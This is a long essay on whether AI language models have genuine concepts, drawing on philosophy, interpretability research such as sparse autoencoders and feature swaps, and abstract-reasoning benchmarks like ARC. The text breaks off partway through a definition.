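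Some of what magicians do on stage is real. Suppose a performer announces that spirits will tell her the product of two large numbers, then works it out in her head. She really does multiply the numbers, even though the spirits are fake. To know this, we would have to find out how she got the answer. Knowing that she set out to deceive us wouldn't help. So even if Feser is right that engineers designed AI to mimic intelligence, this doesn't settle which operations their systems carry out to do it.

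### When is a simulation the real thing?

Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched. But a simulated calculator on a phone does real arithmetic, and a chess game on a screen is a real chess game. The difference seems to be in what each thing consists of. A storm consists of moving air and water, and the simulation has only numbers that describe them. The phone, however, carries out the steps that make up a calculation, and those steps depend on one another in the required way. A simulated operation is the operation itself if the simulation keeps everything the operation consists of.

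Proofs seem to belong with the calculator example. If a computer prints a valid proof that a triangle in a semicircle has a right angle, anyone can check it line by line. But the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the computer produced it. Block's table could print the same valid proof if its programmers had copied it from a textbook. Before saying that a machine *proved* the theorem, we would want to know how it got from one line to the next. If it goes from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" because of the form of the sentences, whatever P and Q are, there is a good case that it is inferring. Ross would deny this because he thinks no physical process has one definite form, but that objection rests on his argument from determinacy, not on the comparison with storms.

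Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* objects to judging models by how they function, because some things we do with words take more than producing the right words. A model can write consoling sentences to a lonely person, but it can't provide company, and it can write about police brutality without ever having felt a baton in its back. Even if an invented account matches a witness's word for word, only the witness's is testimony, because testimony depends on where the words came from.

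The concept of a coconut is about coconuts, and a simulation can leave out that connection just as a simulated storm leaves out the rain. Other parts of having concepts, such as sorting figures, combining ideas and drawing conclusions, look much more like calculation. Anyone who calls these merely simulated should be able to say what the simulation leaves out. Feser would answer that it leaves out the grasp of meaning, but functionalists dispute this.

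Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who takes the possibility of future AI sentience seriously. Crane says that Birch doesn't adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica, and that appealing to computational functionalism here begs the question. Anyone who says that a simulated concept must be a real one because concepts are computations does seem to beg the question, but so does the comparison with stage magic, which assumes that concepts aren't computations.

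### The Church's two statements

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican criticises AI researchers for understanding intelligence "functionally". It says the Turing test counts only performance on specific intellectual tasks and leaves out much of human experience, including abstraction, emotion, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility. It also complains that researchers judge a system by whether its responses are appropriate, "regardless of how those responses are generated".

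That last complaint is Block's, and it is an objection to output equivalence, not to a functionalist who cares how a system generates its responses. The Vatican has a further reason for its view, which comes from Aquinas and resembles Tabaczek's distinction between knowledge and understanding. A machine might imitate *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning, without having *intellectus*, the direct grasp of truth. But the note also says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which is an odd qualification if the difference is one of kind.

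The Vatican also warns against valuing people for the work they can do, because unborn children and unconscious people have the same dignity as everyone else. This important warning concerns a different kind of functionalism, since someone can hold that concepts are functional states and also believe that a person's worth does not depend on having concepts.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraphs 98 and 99 he writes that AI imitates some functions of intelligence without understanding, and also that its internal representations remain unknown. These statements seem to conflict, since it is hard to see how anyone could rule out understanding in a system whose internal workings nobody has fully described.

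*Cultivated, Not Built*, a reply on the forum LessWrong in the voice of an AI model, makes this point about feelings. Its narrator accepts that it has no flesh, no childhood and no relationships through which it matures. But Leo also denies that such systems feel joy or pain, and the narrator objects that this is a claim about what happens inside systems whose designers, as Leo has just acknowledged, don't fully understand them. The narrator adds that researchers at its company have reported "evidence of introspection" in such systems. A model's testimony about itself deserves little weight, given that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly explained how it adds numbers, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it.

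Whether Leo's second statement weakens his first depends on his grounds for the first. You can know without opening a locked box that it contains no square circle, because square circles are impossible, but you can't rule out a cat that way. If Leo thinks that understanding requires a spiritual soul and that no machine has one, he can deny understanding to AI while knowing nothing about its representations. The two statements are then consistent, but the first rests entirely on philosophy and theology, and nothing researchers find inside a network could add support for it. If he means instead that AI shows no sign of understanding, his second statement is a good reason to be less sure of the first.

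### One model, many conversations

Crane argues that a language model has no mind because it has no single perspective on the world. Arnold reconstructed the argument in the interview, and Crane accepted the wording. Having a mind is, in part, being an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single one. Hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting the same model at any moment, and it produces text from all sorts of perspectives. If one person talked like that, we would suspect some kind of breakdown. The argument doesn't depend on there being a soul or on detailed knowledge of what is inside the model.

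A functionalist can reply that Crane has counted the wrong thing, and that if anything here has a point of view, it would be the single running conversation. All these conversations share a stored set of weights, but a file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. Each conversation has its own text and produces its own activation vectors, and what one user types doesn't normally affect the answers another user gets. Similarly, thousands of orchestras could play the same score at once, at different speeds and with different mistakes, and this wouldn't show that any of the performances was incoherent.

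This seems a good answer to the argument from numbers, but it doesn't show that a single conversation has a point of view. A model can play three characters in the same exchange, or take back a claim as soon as the user objects. This inconsistency is a better reason for doubt than the existence of other conversations, because somebody who makes a judgment normally has to stand by it or have a reason for giving it up. Consistency is a matter of degree, though, and engineers can change it. Crane could fall back on his other condition and say that even a perfectly consistent conversation isn't an organism. He would then need to explain why only organisms can have minds, and the number of people using a model would no longer be relevant.

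## Do the internal representations of networks behave like general concepts?

On the functional view, an inner state is a concept if it does a concept's work. For a general concept such as "triangle" or "small", that work has at least four parts:

- The state responds to every case of the kind, in whatever form the case arrives, such as a drawing, a word or a word in another language.
- It ignores differences that don't matter, such as a triangle's colour.
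- It combines with other concepts, so that a system with "small" and "opposite" can work out the opposite of small.
- It affects what the system does when the system uses the concept, and isn't just a by-product that an observer can read off.

Someone who holds the difference-in-kind view could find all four marks in a network and still say that it has only very good phantasms, not concepts. But if networks had no states with these marks, they would lack concepts on the functional view too.

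### Directions and shapes

The linear representation hypothesis is the informal idea that a network stores each concept as a direction in its activation space. Finding that direction by subtracting one average from another, as in the triangle example, suits concepts that come in pairs, such as male and female, but "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the hypothesis to such concepts by giving each one its own vector, and worked out how the vectors for a hierarchy of kinds should be arranged.

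Suppose a model represents "animal" as the vector (2,0), "bird" as (2,1) and "fish" as (2,−1). Going from animal to bird adds (0,1), which is at right angles to (2,0) because 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Specifying the kind of animal therefore doesn't change how strongly the vector represents "animal". Sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, should form simplices, which are triangles for three alternatives and tetrahedra for four. Park and colleagues reported this pattern in the language models Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind.

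Aristotelians define a species by its genus and a difference, as in "a human being is a rational animal". A vector for "bird" that equals the vector for "animal" plus an independent difference looks a lot like such a definition.

But the pattern may be too easy to find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Both are likely in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions are almost always within three degrees of a right angle, and any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

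The method also has a narrow range. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues studied only the last stage of the network, where it scores tokens, and only concepts that fit in a single token. This excludes relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The 2026 paper looks for such hierarchies in the intermediate layers.

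*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to how often words appear together in text. The hierarchy can still reflect real similarities, since words for birds appear near "feathers" largely because birds have feathers. But a tidy arrangement of vectors is at most evidence for the first two marks, and it doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement.

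### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find a direction for "triangle" by averaging, a researcher must already have the concept and some labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input into a short code, whereas a sparse one turns an activation vector $x$ into a very long code in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the strength of one candidate feature, which has its own direction $d_i$. The rebuilt vector is

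$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

and training lowers

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises a bad copy. The second penalises using a lot of features, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

Suppose the available directions are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), and the activation vector is (3,4). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the total strength is 7 with two directions and 5 with one, so training favours the single direction. Researchers hope the directions that allow short descriptions are the ones the network uses.

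Researchers can test that hope by changing the activation vector, a method called steering. Adding a multiple of $d_i$ turns the feature up, and subtracting $f_i d_i$ removes it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early success with Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned up a feature that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started talking about the bridge.

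So that feature wasn't just a by-product. But the test is crude, since putting the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the prompt would also make a model talk about the bridge. Features also vary in how well they pass it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. A feature can therefore respond to a concept but play little part in how the model uses it.

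### "Small" in three languages

A more demanding test is to change one part of a task and check whether the rest adjusts. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose addition they traced. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder to change one part of the task.

Many of the same features were at work each time. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified wiring diagram for every language. The researchers then made three kinds of swap:

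| What they replaced | What the model then gave |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" features with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" features with "hot" features | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Features for one language with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the features both combine and affect the output, because each part changed while the other two stayed the same. However, the synonym swap required an unnaturally high strength, about six times the features' normal level.

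A similar swap worked on facts. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when the researchers replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". Some of the other replacements, all places that aren't American states, needed a stronger intervention. The mechanism seems to have a slot that fits states better than other places.

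Lindsey and colleagues measured how common shared features are by comparing paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did.

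The shared features for "large" still connected more strongly to English words than to words in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether models simply translate everything into English by retraining them on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language. These representations also seem to matter more as models develop. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work in which the share of neurons common to several languages rose from one generation of models to the next, and switching off those neurons did disproportionate damage.

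The representation of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the four marks rather well. The evidence is weakest for the first mark, because the experiments tested only three languages and a handful of adjectives, which is far from every case. They also don't show a connection between the representation and small things, so Harnad's worry about a learner who has only dictionaries remains.

### Variables in a language model

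A critic can always suspect that a network relies on associations between words. To rule this out, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used random words, so that only the pattern of repetition helped. The model was given two examples of a pattern, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", and then "glass hat", which it had to complete with "glass". This pattern is called ABA, and the other pattern tested was ABB. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used similar patterns in 1999 to test seven-month-old infants. Llama 3 70B, an open model, got 95 per cent right.

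Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that select which earlier positions to take information from. They found three groups of heads. In early layers, some heads compare the third word of an example with the two before it and pass on the place of the match, roughly "same as the first". Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that the next word will also be "same as the first". Heads in later layers then retrieve the word in that place.

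To test the early heads, the researchers used examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in the same word, but that word repeats the first word in one example and the second in the other. They copied a head's output at the final word from one run into another. If this shifted the model's answer toward the other rule, the head had to be passing on the word's role and not just "lamp", since "lamp" was the final word in both runs.

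They also switched off the heads that had scored highest in the copying test, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only after nearly all the heads were off.

"Same as the first" is a fairly pure abstraction, because it leaves out everything about a word except its place in a pattern. It also avoids much of the grounding problem, since the repetitions are in the text itself. But the heads' outputs still carried traces of the particular words, which Yang and colleagues think might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

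### More variety, more abstraction

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern to find out when such mechanisms appear. They averaged the activation vectors for each of the two roles, then subtracted one average from a network's activations and added the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the opposite rule's answer.

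| Training | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Every token always in the same role | near 0% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed on new cases. The networks with 100 tokens and two rules got at least 95 per cent of answers right but had a flip rate of only 5 per cent, so they had found some other way to solve the task. After much more training, their flip rate rose sharply, much as the network on the 113-hour clock moved from memorising to calculating.

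The networks trained with each token always in the same role also answered almost perfectly, until Li and Webb reversed the roles. Those with small vocabularies then failed, because they had learned which tokens go in which role, and this had been enough to answer correctly without the rule.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent in two cases and was about 90 per cent in the third. Even multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, developed the mechanism. This supports Buckner's view that a learner can reach abstractions without built-in symbols. It also fits the small example with triangles, because a more varied sample gives a network more details to leave out.

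### Do different models find the same concepts?

If the data matters more than the design, different networks should end up with similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further, suggesting that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from text and another from pictures. They called this the "platonic representation hypothesis" and tested it by checking whether the items closest together in one model are also closest together in another. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement.

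Later work supports a more modest version. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the vectors different language models use for tokens have similar arrangements. However, the models were trained on much the same text, which could by itself explain the similarity. Models can also agree with one another but differ from humans, as Chlapanis and colleagues found with words like "justice".

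A realist about universals can take convergence as support, because learners who encounter the same kinds of things ought to find the same kinds. A nominalist can explain it by shared data and training methods. Only agreement between systems with very different experience would favour the realist, and 0.16 isn't much agreement.

### Robins and penguins

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people's typicality ratings from three classic 1970s studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

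They first sorted each model's vectors into groups automatically and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

They then checked whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. Most models did badly, with correlations below 0.2 with people's typicality ratings, while BERT's correlation was 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality.

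Shani and colleagues also measured how economical the groupings were. Their score adds the information a grouping carries about its items to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. If eight items fall into two equal groups, learning an item's group tells you

$$\log_2 8 - \log_2 4 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

about which item it is. Four groups of two would raise this to 2 bits but bring the items closer to their centres. The models' groups got lower, and so better, scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

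This last conclusion seems too strong. The algorithm that formed the models' groups searches for groups with small distances to the centre, which is half of what the score measures. This gave those groups an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The scores also had no clear relation to how well the models did on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

The typicality result is more solid, but it matters less for universals than it may seem. A penguin is completely a bird, and people who rate it as a poor example know this. Aquinas could put the pull of the robin down to phantasms and say that the concept covers both birds equally. On that view, a network that gets the borders right and the typicality wrong has missed the less important part. Psychologists who think that human concepts are built around typical examples would disagree. (Shani and colleagues needed access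 to the models' vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.)

### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example, in which two networks produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by the standard method to copy the first one's output.

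Because the inputs are points on a page, the researchers could draw what each inner unit does as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and one mechanism produces both sides of the skull. The trained network's pictures are a patchwork until the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network only smears the picture.

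The two skull networks are a real example of what the imaginary polygon-sorting machines illustrated, where one machine counted corners and another measured angles. They produce the same output but are organised differently inside. If either network has anything like a concept of symmetry, it is the bred one, because nothing in the trained network produces symmetry across both sides at once.

Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that one idea is split among separate mechanisms, which also interfere with unrelated ones. They suspect that large models have the same problem. When they asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly said 9 in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it said 10 every time, though a general concept of number should apply equally to any objects.

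But the skull is an extreme case. The trained network had to learn only one picture and never had to generalise, so a patchwork worked well enough. Li and Webb's networks didn't develop an abstract mechanism from 200 examples either. A language model benefits much more from reusing its mechanisms, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature for 6 plus 9 in both sums and journal citations.

Kumar and colleagues accept that signs of fracture are harder to find in newer models. They reply that the network trained to draw a skull also produces a flawless image, even though its internal representation is fractured, so good answers can't show that the problem has gone. They are right, and checking for fracture therefore requires examining the models' internal representations.

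Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something closer to a unified representation. They report that recent models have a privileged set of internal representations that the models can put into words, keep active on request and use in flexible reasoning, with a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath it. The same model may therefore have some concepts that are available for many uses and others that are scattered among special-purpose mechanisms.

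### Features that miss cases

Much of this evidence depends on imperfect tools. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that as a sparse autoencoder gets more features, a general feature such as "maths" tends to split into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". A general feature can also miss cases it appears to cover. One that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" activated instead.

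This happens because the autoencoder is penalized for using many features. Describing an elephant with both an "animal" feature and an "elephant" feature incurs a larger penalty than using one "elephant" feature that includes being an animal. The "animal" feature then responds to every animal except elephants, so it badly fails the first mark. But this is a failure of the autoencoder, and the network itself may still treat elephants as animals.

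The tools can also produce false positives. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent responses to human emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in AI research. Sparse autoencoders, and even some causal analyses, have produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were random.

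Researchers also disagree about how well the features work for steering models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of rap lyrics from Stanford about the field's disputes, cites one paper in which simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering and another that argues the reverse. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) propose as a compromise that the method is weak for acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind but strong for discovering ones nobody thought to look for.

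Some researchers now want to go back to studying individual neurons. The field gave up on this because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable.

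*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has a single, interpretable effect, but the two Johns share only a name, so what it adds looks more like a word than a concept.

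### Are the features real?

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that research of this kind rests on reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They compare it to IQ. Early psychometricians used factor analysis to reduce many test scores to one number, then treated that number as a real thing called intelligence. As the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected, the same mathematics will produce a factor from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues give the examples of oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. They add that AI researchers from different labs don't agree on what internal representations are or how to find them.

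Nominalists have long said much the same about universals, and Gould himself accused the psychometricians of "a Platonic belief". The charge is fair when someone has only extracted a direction from data, because an autoencoder will always return some list of features, just as factor analysis always returns some factor.

This criticism applies less to experiments that intervene on the network. Nobody could directly raise a person's level of Spearman's general factor to see whether their test scores rose, but Lindsey and colleagues could swap a model's representation of "small" for "hot" and predict what it would say in Chinese. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that all explanations in the field should be causal and open to refutation. If changing a feature has the predicted effect, the feature is at least a real part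 of how the network works, even if researchers disagree about what to call it.

Intervening isn't enough on its own, because pushing a network's activations hard enough in almost any direction will change its output somehow. Sutter and colleagues also used interventions to match algorithms to random networks. The convincing studies have a control. Yang and colleagues compared the heads they had picked with others from the same layers, and Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before measuring what changing them did.

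Even a good control doesn't prove the label is right. The features for "small" also fit "small or slightly below average", and swapping them for the features for "hot" would give the same result under either label. To distinguish the two labels, a researcher needs cases where they imply different results, preferably cases that are new to the network.

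## Do networks apply concepts correctly to cases unlike their training data?

Someone who learned "triangle" from drawings in a schoolbook can apply the concept to a road sign or a slice of pizza. A learner that had only stored the drawings, or some accidental feature of them, couldn't do this. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), defines abstract reasoning as working out a rule from limited data and applying it to new situations. By that standard, GPT-4 was far behind people in 2023.

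Few cases are new to a language model trained on much of the internet. To test models on unfamiliar cases, researchers write new puzzles, describe languages that nobody speaks, or use unsolved mathematical problems.

### Puzzles that fit more than one rule

In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to remove the highest and lowest objects, whatever their shape or colour. ConceptARC, published in 2023, is a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different.

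Testers usually give language models the grids as numbers, with one number for each colour. This creates shortcuts that a person looking at the colours would never notice. Suppose blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4, and the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle of a row:

| Row | As numbers | Number in the middle position | Second-smallest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | 2 | 2 |
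| Example: yellow, green, blue | 4 3 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Test: red, green, yellow | 2 3 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test: red, yellow, green | 2 4 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both rules fit the examples, and both give the right answer to the first test. Only the second test separates them.

Models do use rules like the one in the last column. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a 2025 study from Mitchell's group, Beger, Yi and colleagues had three models of that year state their rule along with their answer to each of 480 ConceptARC puzzles. For a puzzle about the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

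OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of the puzzles, and people solved 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave with correct answers.

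When the models were also given pictures, o3 had almost the reverse problem, often stating the intended rule but failing to draw the right grid. The share of puzzles it solved fell to 29 per cent, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent.

These results show that the models often missed the *human* concept, but they could have done so and still formed another concept. "The second-smallest number" is as general as "the one in the middle", since it applies to any list of different numbers, and it also fits both examples. People prefer "the one in the middle" because they see objects in positions and assume the colour codes are arbitrary. Still, a model that shares our concepts has to share some of these preferences, or its answers will differ from ours on new cases.

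In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack good ways to measure it. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and brings up Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was reacting to tiny movements that people made when it reached the right number. Setting it more sums in the usual way would not have revealed this, but it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

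### The latest ARC scores

Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to explore to find out what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for the leading models of November 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
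|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

People average 64 per cent on the first version's public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier than the hidden ones. Scores on the third version rose very fast. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the record on 24 July was 30.2 per cent.

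Some of that rise came from changes in how testers run the models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the higher scores seem the fairer measure of what these models can work out.

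Mitchell's 2023 finding of a large gap therefore no longer holds for scores. Her group's later worry about shortcuts is harder to dismiss, because each puzzle has only one or two test grids, and some shortcuts may give the same answers on them as the intended rule. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to the standard numbers used for colours in the first two versions of ARC.

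### Ten tests of one rule

One remedy is to test each rule more often. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of the ConceptARC type, each with three examples and ten test grids.

The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

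If a model either had a puzzle's rule and applied it without error or lacked the rule entirely, it would solve all ten grids in about 63 per cent of the puzzles and none in the rest. If it instead had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1 per cent of the puzzles and at least one in nearly all of them. The actual results lie between these extremes. The model seems to have found rules that work for only some grids, or to have found the right rule and applied it unreliably.

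It also did better on some concepts than others, getting 83 per cent of the grids right for "centre" but only 36 per cent for "same and different" and 33 per cent for "count". Ten tests can't explain these differences, but they do show that a single right answer is weak evidence that a model has the concept of sameness.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the top models on the ARC leaderboards. They also found that one small network, which they trained from scratch, failed in large part because it had too few examples. It solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58 per cent when given 24. People can often solve such puzzles with three examples, so the network learned less efficiently than people do, but it eventually generalized far better than its first results suggested.

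### Languages that nobody speaks

In a puzzle, the solver has to discover the rule. Researchers can also create new cases by stating a rule that contradicts almost everything in the training text and testing whether a model can follow it.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested language models on invented languages to challenge the view that these models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described each language in English, gave no examples of correct answers, and collected 50 answers per task from each of five model set-ups. The models were old by the time the study came out that September. They included GPT-4o and Qwen3, which the researchers ran with and without written reasoning.

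In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In some prompts, they told the model to ignore the list and write an ordinary story. In others, they said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs after the first instruction and 57 per cent after the second. If models merely echoed their prompts, both kinds of story would contain about the same number of rare pairs.

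In another task, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each verb. English verbs that occur close together usually have related meanings. When the researchers added an instruction that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first, the paired verbs became less similar in meaning in every model.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In the first system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. Each translation had to combine about 15 rules, including this one. Qwen3 with written reasoning sometimes produced the exact answer. In a harder version, where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity to the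 correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and the two weakest models scored 0.

Even one model's success refutes the claim that *no* language model can get beyond surface patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the tasks before. But the failures show how much these models still relied on familiar forms. Someone who fully had the concept of past tense could still apply it when the ending looked strange, though she might lose track of 15 rules at once.

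Searle would say that the English in these prompts is also just shapes to the model, and no result of this kind could refute him. But the results are evidence against the weaker claim that a model follows English instructions only when the answer is already likely in its training text.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o once correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and when asked whether its own words rhymed, it answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

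Their explanation starts from how exams work. A teacher can't check a student's use of a concept in every case, so she picks a few questions that nobody with a *human* misunderstanding would get right. If someone wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, she will give that definition and write haikus to match. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Let $F_h$ be all the ways in which people interpret a concept, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

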